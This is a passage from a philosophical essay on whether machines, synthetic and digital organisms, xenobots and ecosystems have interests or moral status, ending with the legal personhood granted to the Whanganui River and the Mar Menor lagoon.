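To support this conclusion, Basl adapts Routley's story of the last person alive. The last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. Basl expects readers to agree that she has no duty to spare them, and nearly everyone will. But Moosavi points out that she might have no duty either because the artefacts have interests that do not matter or because they have no interests.

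The choice between these explanations affects what the story shows about plants. Many people who would let the woman smash her toaster would object if she felled the last oak. A biocentrist can take this as evidence that the oak has a kind of good that the toaster lacks. Basl's argument requires both to have the same kind of good, and his only reason for thinking they do is the etiological account. He can also argue that the objection to felling the oak may concern the woman's character or the oak's beauty, as it may with the crystals in Mammoth Cave. That would explain the objection without appealing to the oak's good, but it would not show that this good counts for nothing.

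In earlier work, Basl gave two other reasons not to worry about machines. He argued that people mostly use them as intended anyway, and that the interests of beings with minds always come first. Moosavi replies that people do sometimes use machines for other purposes, and that it is unclear why even such a being's passing whim should outrank a genuine interest.

### Ends on loan from a designer

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) traces the idea that artefacts get their purposes from outside, while organisms seem to have purposes from within. Taylor relied on this idea when he called a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's goals "original". Basl and Ronald Sandler ask what "derivative" could mean here.

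Calling a thing's ends "derivative" could mean that the thing exists only because it is useful to somebody else. But farmers bred sheep for their own purposes, and a broken leg is still bad for a sheep. That may be because sheep can feel, so wheat is a fairer test, and blight seems as bad for wheat as for wild grass. "Derivative" could also mean that nobody can explain the thing's ends without mentioning somebody else's intentions. But parents shape their children's ambitions, and the ambitions still belong to the children.

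Moosavi proposes a better account of what it means for a car's ends to depend on ours. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is the capacity people want. If a car came into existence with nobody to want anything from it, none of its capacities would be a function, and it could not fail at anything. The roots of a tree, by contrast, would be for absorbing water even if no people or other animals benefited from the tree. Moosavi reasons that every function must benefit something, so if nothing outside the tree explains why absorbing water is a benefit, the tree must be what benefits. Wheat likewise has some ends, such as staying alive, that do not depend on the farmer, even though others do.

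This reply distinguishes the corkscrew from the weed, but it assumes that calling something a function already means calling its effect good for somebody. Many philosophers of biology reject that assumption, as Moosavi acknowledges. A sentientist could say that roots absorb water, that natural selection explains why trees have them, and that talk of what roots are "for" is convenient shorthand. Moosavi's argument shows what follows from taking such talk literally, but it gives people who don't take it literally little reason to start. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that trees have interests, not that those interests matter morally.

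### Arto and the candle flame

We can also separate organisms from tools by what they do now instead of how they came about. Holm developed this approach in 2012 in response to Gary Varner, who held that only natural selection can give a mindless organism interests. Holm imagines Arto, a single-celled organism that scientists build from non-living chemicals. Arto has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, and it can survive and reproduce in a dish, but none of its parts has an evolutionary history. If Arto's membrane tears and it begins to die, Varner's view implies that nothing has gone wrong for it, although the same tear would harm a yeast cell.

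Holm proposes instead that something is in a mindless organism's interest if and only if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. A system maintains itself when it acts on its surroundings in ways that preserve some of the conditions it needs to exist. Arto's membrane, for example, lets in the materials Arto uses to repair the membrane. A corkscrew does nothing to keep itself in existence, so it has no interests. On this account, researchers can discover an organism's interests by observing how it works, without reconstructing its ancestry.

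Holm's account also handles cases where a trait is selected for but is bad for the organism. Scientists created the oncomouse, a laboratory mouse with an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. They chose the gene for that effect, so on an etiological account the gene's function is to cause cancer. Holm can still say that the cancer harms the mouse.

The difficulty is that a candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Hurricanes maintain themselves too. Holm could exclude both by requiring a system to make distinct parts that each contribute to the whole, as a cell does. He prefers to accept that flames have interests, and treats whether those interests matter morally as a further question.

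Basl replied the same year, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, that Arto does not require a new theory. Design is a kind of selection, so the function of Arto's membrane is to filter because its makers chose it for that. Basl adds that his own view is more modest than Holm's, because Holm's may imply that hurricanes have interests.

Basl admits that his account gives no interests to an organism that comes together by pure chance. He finds this acceptable, and compares such an organism to an object exactly like a clock that a man produces by accident when he throws spare gears over his shoulder. The object isn't for telling the time, so it fails at nothing if nobody winds it. Basl's view doesn't license cruelty to a dog that forms by chance, because the dog would still have a mind and the interests that go with it.

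However, the clock is not a close parallel to a mindless organism. The accidental clock would lie there, whereas an accidental bacterium would feed, pump out salts and repair its DNA. Disinfectant seems bad for the bacterium however it came about. Holm's account fits ordinary judgement better here, but worse in the case of the flame.

### McShane's exploding car

McShane argues that neither a thing's history nor its ability to maintain itself settles what harms it. A plant whose ancestors lived somewhere warm and wet may have evolved leaf pores that release a lot of water to keep it cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores still have that function, but performing it may kill the plant. Designers' purposes don't settle what harms a thing either. McShane imagines a car with a button that blows it up after a delay long enough for the driver to escape. The button works as designed when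 the car explodes, but it is hard to see how exploding benefits the car.

Basl's reply to cases like the leaf pores is that ends are nested. The pores are for releasing a lot of water, but also for releasing an amount that suits the environment, and ultimately for keeping the plant alive. McShane answers that survival would have to take priority, and that the account could still not count a new mutation as good for a plant, since no ancestor was selected for having it. This last point does not seem to work against the definitions Moosavi quotes, which require past selection for the end but not for whatever promotes it. On those definitions, a new mutation that helps a plant survive a drought can be good for the plant, because survival is an end that was selected for in the past.

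The exploding car is a more serious problem for Basl. He could say that its makers also chose it to run, and that exploding defeats that purpose, but he would still have to say that the explosion is good for the car in one respect. Plant reproduction raises a similar problem. A plant short of water may put all its energy into seeds and die, which looks like a sacrifice of its own good, much like the salmon's decline after spawning.

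Holm escapes these objections by counting only self-maintenance, but McShane asks why that ability should decide what can be harmed. People who depend on others for their survival can be harmed, and ethicists usually think that dependence strengthens their claims. Holm could answer that even a newborn digests its milk and heals its cuts, so it maintains itself in his sense although it cannot find food. Moosavi raises a different objection, using an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river lodges against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick helps to keep itself in place, but nobody thinks it benefits from staying.

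McShane does not replace the old theories with a new one. She leaves open the possibility that plants have no interests, and that humans, who readily see effort and purpose in living things, only imagine that plants do.

### Two escapes for the biocentrist

Basl ends his book by listing ways to resist his argument, such as finding a better account of purposes or another reason to treat tools differently from organisms. Dunnington suggests two more.

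Biocentrists could base moral status on something other than welfare. They might say, for instance, that a living thing deserves respect because of what it is, whether or not anything can be good for it. Then even if corkscrews have a welfare, it would not follow that they have moral status. But if nothing can go well or badly for a weed, it is unclear what respecting it would involve beyond admiring it or leaving it alone, which people can also do with a canyon.

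Biocentrists could also give up the assumption that only natural processes exist. A religious biocentrist might hold that a thing has a welfare only if God selected it for some purpose, which would include weeds and exclude corkscrews. Dunnington is right that Basl's argument has less force against someone who believes this. But the believer still has to explain why God's purpose for a weed belongs to the weed, when a manufacturer's purpose for a corkscrew does not belong to the corkscrew. If God made grass to feed cattle, being eaten might count as good for the grass. The believer would also have to decide whether organisms that people design have a welfare.

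### A bacterium with 473 genes

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and put it into a cell from which they had removed the original genome. The cell lived and divided. The team then removed as many genes as they could, and in 2016 they announced a version called JCVI-syn3.0 with 473 genes, fewer than any organism then known to grow on its own in the laboratory. The functions of 149 were unknown.

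JCVI-syn3.0 is alive on almost any definition. It takes in food, builds its own parts and divides about every three hours, though it needs a rich broth that supplies most of its building blocks. Its genome is more than twice as long as that of Sukunaarchaeum, the microbe that makes almost nothing except what it needs to replicate.

Holm explains that a synthetic genome is compatible with tracing ends to natural selection, because evolution produced both the sequence that the Venter team copied and the rest of the cell. Holm therefore distinguishes synthetic organisms like this one from artefactual organisms like Arto, which use no material from existing life. Varner can say that the minimal bacterium inherited its ends from its natural ancestors. Basl and Holm also grant it interests. So does Moosavi, because its membrane would keep it alive even if nobody had a use for it.

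The accounts disagree about what is good for JCVI-syn3.0. The researchers selected cells for having few genes, and the small genome made the bacteria grow much more slowly than the version they started from. On Basl's account, having a small genome seems to be one of the bacterium's ends, along with survival and reproduction, which it inherited from its ancestors. On Holm's account, the bacterium has no interest in having a small genome. In 2023 Jay Lennon of Indiana University and colleagues reported that a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0 had recovered all its lost fitness after 2,000 generations of evolution in the laboratory. By then its descendants had their own history of natural selection, which would satisfy Varner even if their ancestor had been as artificial as Arto.

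If someone builds an Arto, people will first have to decide whether it is alive. Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues (2006), in *The imitation game*, propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for thinking machines. A natural cell acts as the judge and exchanges signals with another natural cell and an artificial one. The artificial cell passes if the judge cannot tell the two apart. The signals might be small molecules, like those bacteria release to sense how many neighbours they have, or, in a harder version of the test, mechanical forces.

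The test avoids having to define life, but a device that merely released the right molecules could pass an easy version. Cronin and colleagues accept that an artificial cell might pass one version and fail a stricter one. Passing would also not show that the cell has a good of its own, because responding like a bacterium is not the same as being able to fare well or badly. But a biocentrist who infers that *E. coli* has a good from the way it swims towards sugar would find it hard not to infer the same about an artificial cell that behaved just like the bacterium.

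### Frog cells in a new shape

Xenobots are clumps of living cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, less than a millimetre across. Researchers at Tufts University and the University of Vermont announced the first ones in 2020. A computer program generated random arrangements of skin and heart-muscle cells, simulated how each would move, and repeatedly kept and varied the best ones. The researchers then built some of these designs by hand, and the beating heart cells pushed them along the bottom of a dish. In later work, skin cells formed balls on their own and swam using tiny beating hairs called cilia. Xenobots heal when cut and live for a week or so on the yolk in their cells.

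The cells of a xenobot are plainly alive, but it is less clear whether the xenobot is an organism or a group of cells that happen to stick together. In 2021 the researchers reported that swimming xenobots push loose frog cells into piles, and large enough piles become new xenobots. The process stops after a few generations, and people must supply the loose cells, much as they had to supply tiles for the DNA ribbons. Some authors have hesitated to call xenobots organisms because they cannot reproduce repeatedly, but by that reasoning mules would not be organisms either.

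On Basl's account, the answer depends on how a particular xenobot came about. The walking ones have moving as an end, because the program and the researchers selected their shape for it. A ball that formed by itself was not selected as a whole for moving, even if it swims better. Its cells have the ends they evolved in frogs. Their cilia are for sweeping mucus across a tadpole's skin, but the xenobot uses them to swim. This is a real counterpart to McShane's changed climate, and it suggests that history is a poor guide to what is good for the xenobot now.

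Holm's account treats the two kinds of xenobot alike. Both repair themselves, so healing is good for both, although they take in no food and can maintain themselves only until their yolk runs out. On Moosavi's account, it matters who benefits when a cut closes. Healing need not benefit anyone outside the xenobot, but the account does not settle whether it benefits the xenobot itself or just its cells.

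### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and let it run in a simulated computer called Tierra. Copies competed for memory and processing time. The system introduced random errors and deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Shorter programs soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions and could not copy themselves, but they ran the copying instructions of their neighbours. Ray had not designed these programs, which he called parasites, and other programs later evolved resistance to them.

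Avida, which Chris Adami and colleagues developed a few years later, lets researchers study such evolution in controlled experiments. In a 2003 study by Richard Lenski and colleagues, programs earned extra processing time for performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when they did not.

Digital organisms reproduce with variations, as Trifonov's formula requires, and they evolve. NASA's definition excludes them because they are not chemical systems, and any definition that requires metabolism excludes them too. A defender could say that these programs use processing time as living things use energy, but the programs do not build themselves out of processing time.

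The etiological account attributes ends to digital organisms more easily than to xenobots. Tierra's parasites contain the instructions they do because those instructions helped earlier parasites to spread. This may satisfy Varner, since nobody selected the instructions, and he would then have to grant interests to the parasites but deny them to Ray's original program. Basl can attribute ends to both, and to the programs in Avida, because he allows that designers create ends when they set up a process that imitates natural selection.

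Holm's account probably excludes all digital organisms, because a program in memory depends on the computer to hold it together. Tierra tends to delete programs sooner if they make errors, so running without errors does help a program last, but this is a minimal kind of self-maintenance. Moosavi's account gives no clear answer. On that account, a biologist who says that one of a parasitic program's instructions is "for" finding a host has already assumed that something benefits, so the description cannot be used to show that the program does.

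Hardly anyone thinks that Ray wronged his parasites by switching off the computer. Basl can explain this more easily than a biocentrist who accepts the etiological account, because Basl thinks the parasites have a welfare that does not matter morally. But someone who thinks that nothing in a computer's memory can fare well or badly can explain it just as easily.

### What creators owe to artificial life

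In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue that some artificial life might deserve moral consideration for its own sake. They review the features that philosophers have proposed as grounds for moral status, including consciousness, sentience, reasoning and social relationships. A being could in principle have any of these features without being human or having evolved. They argue that a being's material should probably not decide its moral status, because different materials could support the same abilities, and that being made by people should not weaken its claim to moral consideration.

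They think that making a being may add to a person's duties toward it. Parents owe their children more than strangers do, partly because they brought them into existence, and children did not agree to be vulnerable. The creator of an artificial being would be in a similar position. This argument applies only to beings that already have moral status, so it creates no duties toward a corkscrew and cannot help show that a minimal bacterium has moral status.

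Witkowski and Schwitzgebel offer a different argument about mindless life, which starts from people's reluctance to destroy microbes on another world. People might be reluctant only because the microbes are scientifically useful, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it reasonable to hold that the microbes would also have value independent of human purposes. They then suppose that the microbes turned out to be artificial, the remnants of an earlier civilisation. That origin would not make the microbes matter less, and might make them more awe-inspiring. If so, artificial life made on Earth might deserve protection too, depending on why the alien microbes deserve it.

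Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that one reason not to destroy mindless life is that doing so would remove something unique, complex and remarkable from the universe. This is close to Rolston's reason for protecting the Angel Hair crystals, and neither reason shows that the thing protected has moral status. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel define moral consideration partly in terms of whether an entity's suffering is bad, and mindless life cannot suffer. They also speak more broadly of an entity's interests mattering. That could include mindless life only if it has interests, and Basl, Holm and McShane disagree about what would give it any.

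Uniqueness would also protect very few digital organisms, because anyone can copy a program. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that this might make each copy less valuable, but they worry that such reasoning could lead people to treat some humans as replaceable. The worry seems misplaced for mindless programs. Replacing a person is wrong because the person loses something, but a Tierra parasite probably loses nothing when an identical copy survives.

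Their practical proposals concern more sophisticated creations. Because it may be impossible to tell whether some future AI systems are conscious, they recommend not building systems whose claim to humanlike moral consideration is unclear. They also advise designing AI systems to prompt emotional responses in proportion to their real moral status, so that users don't risk their lives for a machine that feels nothing or mistreat one that deserves better. Neither policy would restrict work on minimal bacteria or Avida's digital organisms, which nobody believes have a claim like a human's.

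Biologists might one day agree to call self-copying programs alive. This would not affect the position of Basl, who already accepts that such programs have a welfare but denies that it matters morally, or of Holm, who considers only whether they maintain themselves. It would matter on Goodpaster's view, because a researcher who shut down Avida at the end of an experiment would then be destroying thousands of moral patients, though perhaps very insignificant ones.

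## Rivers, forests and other ecosystems

An ecosystem consists of the organisms in a place and the soil, water and air with which they exchange matter and energy. Some ecologists and many campaigners think that an ecosystem such as a forest or a river is itself alive, in addition to the organisms living in it. It is unclear whether they are right, and whether people owe an ecosystem anything beyond what they owe to its members and to each other.

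### The forest as an organism

In 1916 the American ecologist Frederic Clements argued that a plant community is an organism. When a farmer in the eastern United States abandons a field, weeds cover it first, then pines. Over a century or more, oaks and hickories replace the pines, and after that their own seedlings replace them as they die. Clements thought climate determines this last stage, which he called the climax, and he compared the sequence to an animal growing up. In his view, a forest that regrew after a fire was repeating its development.

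Another American, Henry Gleason, replied in 1926 that each species grows where it can, and that a community is where several species happen to overlap. Ancient pollen later supported his view. It showed that as the ice sheets retreated, North American trees spread north at different speeds and by different routes, and some formed combinations that no longer exist anywhere. In this respect a forest is unlike an animal, whose organs do not travel separately and join up into new animals.

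In 1935 the British botanist Arthur Tansley denied that a community is an organism, though he was willing to call it a "quasi-organism". He introduced the word "ecosystem" for the organisms together with their physical surroundings, and classed ecosystems with other physical systems, from atoms to the universe. He thought scientists partly create these units by picking them out for study, because natural systems overlap and interlock. On this view, the interactions in a wood are real, but the observer chooses where the wood's ecosystem ends.

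The philosophers John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley came closer to Clements in *Varieties of Living Things* (2009). They noticed that the things that copy themselves and form lineages are usually not the things that metabolise as wholes. A human body digests food with the help of bacteria that have their own ancestry, and the mitochondria that power its cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Dupré and O'Malley conclude that life arises when several lineages collaborate in a metabolism. They count partly hostile relationships as collaboration. Plasmids, small loops of DNA inside bacteria, often carry genes that help the host cell resist antibiotics, but they can also kill neighbouring cells that lack the plasmid.

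Dupré and O'Malley draw no sharp line between life and non-life, and they allow that living things might range "from chemical systems to ecosystems". A forest fits their account well because trees pass sugars to fungi and receive minerals in return, and microbes break down dead wood into nutrients that the trees reuse.

But Dupré and O'Malley also hold that a living thing must be able to reproduce. Trees reproduce, and a wood may spread, but a lake does not produce other lakes. Their broad notion of collaboration also seems to count a farm or a sewage works as living. They could accept this, because they suggest only that it might be useful to understand ecosystems as living. This claim is much weaker than Clements's, and it is hard to see how a duty could rest on it.

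### Leopold's community and its defenders

Aldo Leopold had a different reason for thinking that the land matters. As a young forester he helped kill wolves, and he later saw deer multiply and strip the mountains of plants. He came to think that people should judge an action by whether it preserves the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community. A community does not have to be an organism, so his land ethic does not depend on Clements's claim that it is one.

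The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott became the land ethic's best-known defender. In a 1980 essay he contrasted it with animal liberation, which treats pain as the main evil. The land ethic judges actions by their effect on the whole ecological community, so it covers soils and waters and permits hunting. Callicott follows David Hume and Charles Darwin in tracing morality to feelings that evolved because they held human groups together. He argues that people have these feelings towards members of their community, and that they have learned from ecology that this community is much larger than they had realised.

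Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, asks whether Leopold had in mind a moral community, whose members respect one another's interests, or an ecological community, whose members only depend on one another, often by eating one another. A tapeworm and its host belong to the same ecological community. Learning that we share one with a marsh does not by itself give us a reason to treat the marsh as a fellow citizen.

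Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, objected in 1983 that if the good of the whole decides everything, culling humans could be justified for the same reason as culling deer. He called this "environmental fascism". Callicott later answered that the land ethic adds to older duties rather than replacing them. In his view, duties to family and fellow citizens normally come first, although a strong interest of a wider community can outweigh a weak interest of a closer one. This avoids the cull, but someone weighing an ancient forest against loggers' jobs still has to say what the forest stands to lose, which brings back the question of whether a forest has a good of its own.

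Rolston states the case against this fairly. The parts of an organism work together, but each organism in an ecosystem acts for itself. Black walnut trees poison their neighbours, and chokecherries feed blackbirds only because the birds may spread their seeds. Rolston nonetheless thinks it is a mistake to look for the unity of an organism in an ecosystem. He argues that a loose system of competitors has produced every organism, and he calls the value of such a system "systemic value". Critics can reply that a source of good things need not have a good of its own. Nothing is good or bad for a quarry, for example, even if its stone was used to build a fine cathedral.

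Lawrence Johnson makes the most direct case in *A Morally Deep World* (1991). He argues that species and ecosystems are living entities whose interests lie in continuing to function as the kind of thing they are. A wood can outlast every tree in it, so its life is not just the sum of theirs, and it can decline while some of its trees flourish. Johnson is the only one of these defenders who relies on the claim that an ecosystem is alive.

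### Goals and by-products

The American philosopher Harley Cahen had already argued against this kind of reasoning in 1988. Many people think plants have interests because they pursue biological goals so tenaciously, and Cahen asked whether ecosystems have goals too. He pointed out that the parts of a system may pursue goals and also have effects that are not goals of anything.

Suppose that hurricanes often hit an island, and its most common tree evolves a thick trunk and low growth because trees with this shape survived storms and left more seedlings. These trees also shelter the plants around them, so the whole woodland recovers faster after a storm. The trunk's strength serves a goal of the tree, but the woodland's resilience is only a by-product. Cahen held that goals can give rise to interests but by-products cannot. If he is right, a storm that destroys the woodland frustrates the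 interests of many trees but not of the woodland itself. He allowed that ecosystems could have goals if natural selection acted on whole communities, but most biologists explained adaptation by selection among individuals.

Basl reaches a similar conclusion from the etiological account, on which a thing's ends are the effects for which it was selected. According to Dunnington, Basl finds evidence that selection acts on some groups of organisms, but rarely on species and never on ecosystems. An insect colony might therefore have a welfare while the forest around it has none. Even people who reject Basl's main conclusion and think that a welfare is enough for moral status cannot extend moral status to forests on this ground.

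One reply is that selection can act on whole ecosystems. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew thale cress in pots of soil, used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next round, and repeated the process. A second line, selected for small plants, came to differ from the first. But people did the selecting, so the experiment does not show that anything similar happens in the wild. The result is also unwelcome to ecocentrists, because Basl treats deliberate selection as a source of ends, and on his account a pot of soil in a laboratory could have a welfare while the Amazon rainforest could not.

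The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has argued that ecosystems can evolve without reproducing, because some persist while others collapse. But if persisting is enough for selection, hard cliffs that outlast soft ones have also undergone it, and hardness then looks like one of a cliff's goals.

Johnson replied in a 1992 article that interests do not have to arise at the level where selection acts. Selection may favour particular genes, he argued, but the resulting organisms cooperate in larger wholes, which can have natures and interests of their own. Holm's account, which grounds interests in self-maintenance, could support him. Trees in the Amazon release water vapour that falls as rain on other trees, so the forest helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But a candle flame also helps to maintain the conditions it needs, and anyone who doubts that a flame has interests will doubt that the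 forest does.

Dupré and O'Malley's work suggests a further reply, that the stability of an animal's body also results from cells and bacteria each acting on their own. This makes Cahen's distinction less sharp but does not remove it. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and can pass them on only through the body's eggs or sperm, so selection has shaped them to serve the whole body, whereas the trees in a wood compete for light. A lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, falls somewhere in between, and Cahen's argument is much weaker against a lichen than against a wood.

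I think Cahen is right that a forest's stability is not the forest's goal. Callicott and Rolston do not rely on goals, so this does not refute them, but it does leave them without an account of how anything can be good or bad for the forest itself.

### Where an ecosystem stops

Even if ecosystems have interests, people need to know which thing has them. A rotting log is an ecosystem, and so are the wood around it and the river basin around the wood. Burning the log destroys one of these and hardly affects the others. It is also unclear when an ecosystem begins and ends. The web page *Environmental Ethics* quotes a critic of ecology who argues that "ecosystems never die; they just fade into other ecosystems". A lake that fills with silt becomes a marsh and later a meadow. If nobody can tell whether the lake has died or only grown older, it is unclear whether dredging it would save its life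 or interrupt its development.

Johnson thinks that people can tell ecosystems apart well enough. This answers the complaint that their edges are fuzzy well, since mountains also have fuzzy edges and people can still identify Everest. But an ecologist who follows the flow of water will draw different boundaries from one who follows a food web, even if both draw them sharply. As with viruses, the difficulty is partly that the criteria conflict. Tansley could choose the boundary that suited his research, but a duty to an ecosystem needs a boundary that does not depend on anyone's research.

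The case for the moral status of ecosystems would be stronger if each ecosystem had a normal state to which it returned. An essay on the website OpenMind lists Leopold, Callicott and Rolston among believers in some version of a "balance of nature", and cites Rolston's description of homeostasis as the most important law in ecological theory. Most ecologists now think that fire, storms and shifts in climate keep many ecosystems changing. Dussault proposed replacing talk of welfare with talk of health, partly to help ecocentrists as well as biocentrists. Such change is a problem for this proposal too, because a forest's health requires some standard of normal functioning.

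Callicott responded by revising Leopold's rule so that people should disturb ecosystems only on a normal scale and at a normal pace. A storm may flatten a few hectares, whereas loggers can clear a region in a decade. The revised rule can guide behavior, but it doesn't show that breaking it wrongs the ecosystem.

### The Whanganui River

Lawmakers have to settle these boundaries, because a court has to know who the parties to a case are. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament settled a dispute over the Whanganui River that the river's iwi (Māori tribes) had pursued for more than 160 years, according to the MP Adrian Rurawhe (RNZ, 2017). The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes "all its physical and metaphysical elements". A separate section declares Te Awa Tupua a legal person.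 The Act defines the river to include its bed, its tributaries, and lakes and wetlands that connect with it only some of the time.

Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the iwi with interests in it and the other by the government. Together they form an office called Te Pou Tupua, whose purpose is to be the river's "human face", and they must act in its interests. Officials who make decisions about the river under certain other laws must take its status into account but keep their discretion.

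The Act transferred the government's parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, but left existing private property rights and all rights to the water unchanged. In *Fluid personality*, the legal scholars Toni Collins and Shea Esterling argue that the Act does not fully redress past wrongs because it still excludes Māori ownership of fresh water.

Whanganui District Council's *Te Awa Tupua* lists 80 million New Zealand dollars in redress and a 30 million dollar fund for the Whanganui River's health. The Irish Times' *Is a River Alive? by Robert Macfarlane* (2025) notes that the river still suffers from pollution and upstream water diversion. The Te Awa Tupua Act could hardly have ended the diversions by itself, since it does not change water rights. It works mainly by changing what officials must consider, and its effects are harder to count than convictions or fines.

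### The Mar Menor

The Mar Menor is a shallow saltwater lagoon of 135 square kilometres on the coast of Murcia in south-eastern Spain. Nitrates from intensive farming fed algal blooms that turned it into what people called "green soup" in 2016, and many fish died in 2019 and 2021. *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* (Grodira and Siyez 2026) reports that a campaign led by the legal philosopher Teresa Vicente collected 639,826 signatures for a law. Parliament passed it in September 2022.

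*Ley 19/2022* (2022), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, recognises the Mar Menor lagoon and its basin as a legal person. It bases their rights on "intrinsic ecological value" (*valor ecológico intrínseco*) and on solidarity between generations. They have rights to exist as an ecosystem, to evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. The law covers a basin of 1,600 square kilometres and the aquifers that can affect the lagoon.

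They explained the right to exist as respect for an "ecological law" that gives the lagoon its balance and its capacity to regulate itself. This is close to the idea that ecosystems have goals, which Cahen rejected. It also leaves unclear which state of the lagoon counts as its own balance. In the 1970s engineers widened a channel to the Mediterranean, the lagoon became less salty, and new species moved in. Restoring the lagoon could mean undoing that change or only the damage from nitrates.

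Three bodies represent the lagoon: a committee of officials and local citizens, a commission of guardians, and a scientific committee. Anyone may also go to court in its name and recover their costs if they win. In November 2024 Spain's Tribunal Constitucional, in *Sentencia 142/2024* (2024), rejected a challenge to the law by more than fifty deputies of the right-wing party Vox, though there was a dissent. Scholars have continued to criticise the law. *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025) argues that nobody has determined what kind of legal person the lagoon is, and cites a warning from the Council of State, which advises the government, that this should be settled before detailed rules are made. The government nevertheless issued the rules in a royal decree, which the BOE (2025) published in February.

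Enforcement began badly. In April 2024 the provincial court, the Audiencia Provincial de Murcia, held in a pollution case that the lagoon itself was the only direct victim, so environmental groups and town councils could not join the case as victims (*Auto nº 146*, 2024). The lagoon's committee could have joined, but the court had no evidence that it had been properly set up.

According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain criminal court case*, the Mar Menor lagoon appeared as victim and private prosecutor in a court in Cartagena on 20 May 2026, represented by six environmental groups and four municipalities. The prosecution seeks seven years in prison for a businessman and about €506,000 in damages for discharges of more than 162,000 cubic metres of polluted water. The judge adjourned the case without a new date because an expert witness was ill. Andalucia Today's *The Mar Menor makes history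 with its own representatives in court* calls a different case the first such trial, against a farmer accused of dumping 70,500 cubic metres.

Spanish News Today's *Three more convictions for illegal wastewater dumping in the Mar Menor* reports that courts had convicted five farmers and managers in the same investigation. These convictions are weak evidence for the power of legal personhood, because the offences predate the law and prosecutors could charge them as ordinary environmental crimes. In August 2026 a farmer who admitted dumping 20,300 cubic metres of brine received a suspended sentence of 15 months. He must pay €4,600 to the Spanish state and €2,300 to the region, according to Murcia Today's *San Javier farmer jailed for dumping brine into the Mar Menor* (2026), which lists no compensation for the lagoon.

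The lagoon's representatives have also had trouble with the governments represented alongside them. Vicente resigned as president of the committee in 2025, accusing the national and regional administrations of blocking its work, though she told Grodira and Siyez that species which had vanished from the lagoon were reappearing. *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (Calvo and Almagro, 2026) describes a regional proposal to reduce penalties for polluters. In October 2026 the committee resolved to send its objections to the regional assembly in the lagoon's name, according to El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026). At the same meeting, citizens' representatives proposed asking for a ban on jet skis. After a long debate, the members decided to first collect evidence for the scientific committee, which is the only way they can learn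 what the lagoon needs.

By December 2026 the state had carried out only about a quarter of its €675 million recovery plan, as Piñero (2026) reports in *Mar Menor*. In October the European Court of Human Rights clarified that the lagoon cannot be a "victim" under the European Convention, because it is neither a person nor a group of people (El País, *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara que no ha avalado la personalidad jurídica*, 2026).

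### What the two laws rest on

A legal person need not be alive. RNZ reported that Chris Finlayson, the minister responsible for the Whanganui settlement, said a river with legal personality was "no stranger than family trusts, or companies". However, the committee that examined the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* presented the legal framework as a result of declaring the river an indivisible and living whole, so the claim that the river is alive played some part in justifying it.

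But the claim came from the Whanganui iwi, who regard the river as an ancestor, and the Act's first stated purpose is to record the government's acknowledgements and apology to them. The Act includes the saying "I am the River and the River is me" among the river's values. A New Zealander who thinks that rivers are just water can support the Act because the country owed the iwi a settlement, much as an atheist can support protecting a temple. Biologists could not refute the claim, because it covers the river's metaphysical elements. The Act therefore rests mainly on Indigenous beliefs and on an agreement with the people who hold them, and legal personality was a convenient way to carry out that agreement.

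The Spanish law never describes the lagoon as alive, and neither of the main reasons given for it depends on the lagoon being an organism. Plaza Martín (2025), in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, recalls that supporters presented the law as a turn to ecocentrism, and the preamble explicitly calls for an ecocentric reading of Spanish law. The preamble also gives a practical reason, that 25 years of ordinary protection had not been enough.

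An Indian court relied more directly on the idea that rivers are alive. In March 2017, within days of New Zealand's Parliament passing the Whanganui bill, the High Court of Uttarakhand state recognised the Ganga and Yamuna rivers as "living entities" with fundamental rights. The ruling was later overturned, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

### Macfarlane's question

The British writer Robert Macfarlane thinks the word "alive" matters. In *Is a River Alive?* (2025) he travels to a cloud forest in Ecuador, the polluted rivers of Chennai in India, and a threatened river in Quebec. According to WordDisk's *Robert Macfarlane's new book is a plea to feel the pulse*, his position is that if a river is alive, perceptions, laws and politics must change to recognise it. He writes of rivers "who flow", because "which" makes them sound like things.

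Open Letters Review's *Is a River Alive? by Robert Macfarlane* argues that rivers are plainly not alive, since they are currents of water running along grooves in the ground. Macfarlane himself wonders whether granting selfhood to rivers is "a kind of cosplay animism", according to The Week's *Is a River Alive?*. NHBS's *Book review* finds that he gives no straightforward answer to the question in his title.

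Even if Macfarlane is wrong that rivers are alive, he could be right that people treat a river better when they speak of it as a living being. The two statutes are a rough test of this, and they do not support him. New Zealand's Parliament called its river living but left existing water rights untouched, while Spain's let anyone sue on behalf of its lagoon without calling it living. Two laws from such different countries prove little, and a defender of Macfarlane can say that the language matters earlier, when campaigners are collecting signatures. The Whanganui iwi kept up their claim for generations, and their belief that the river is an ancestor surely helped. But they already held that belief, and it is doubtful that calling a river living can give strangers the same attachment.

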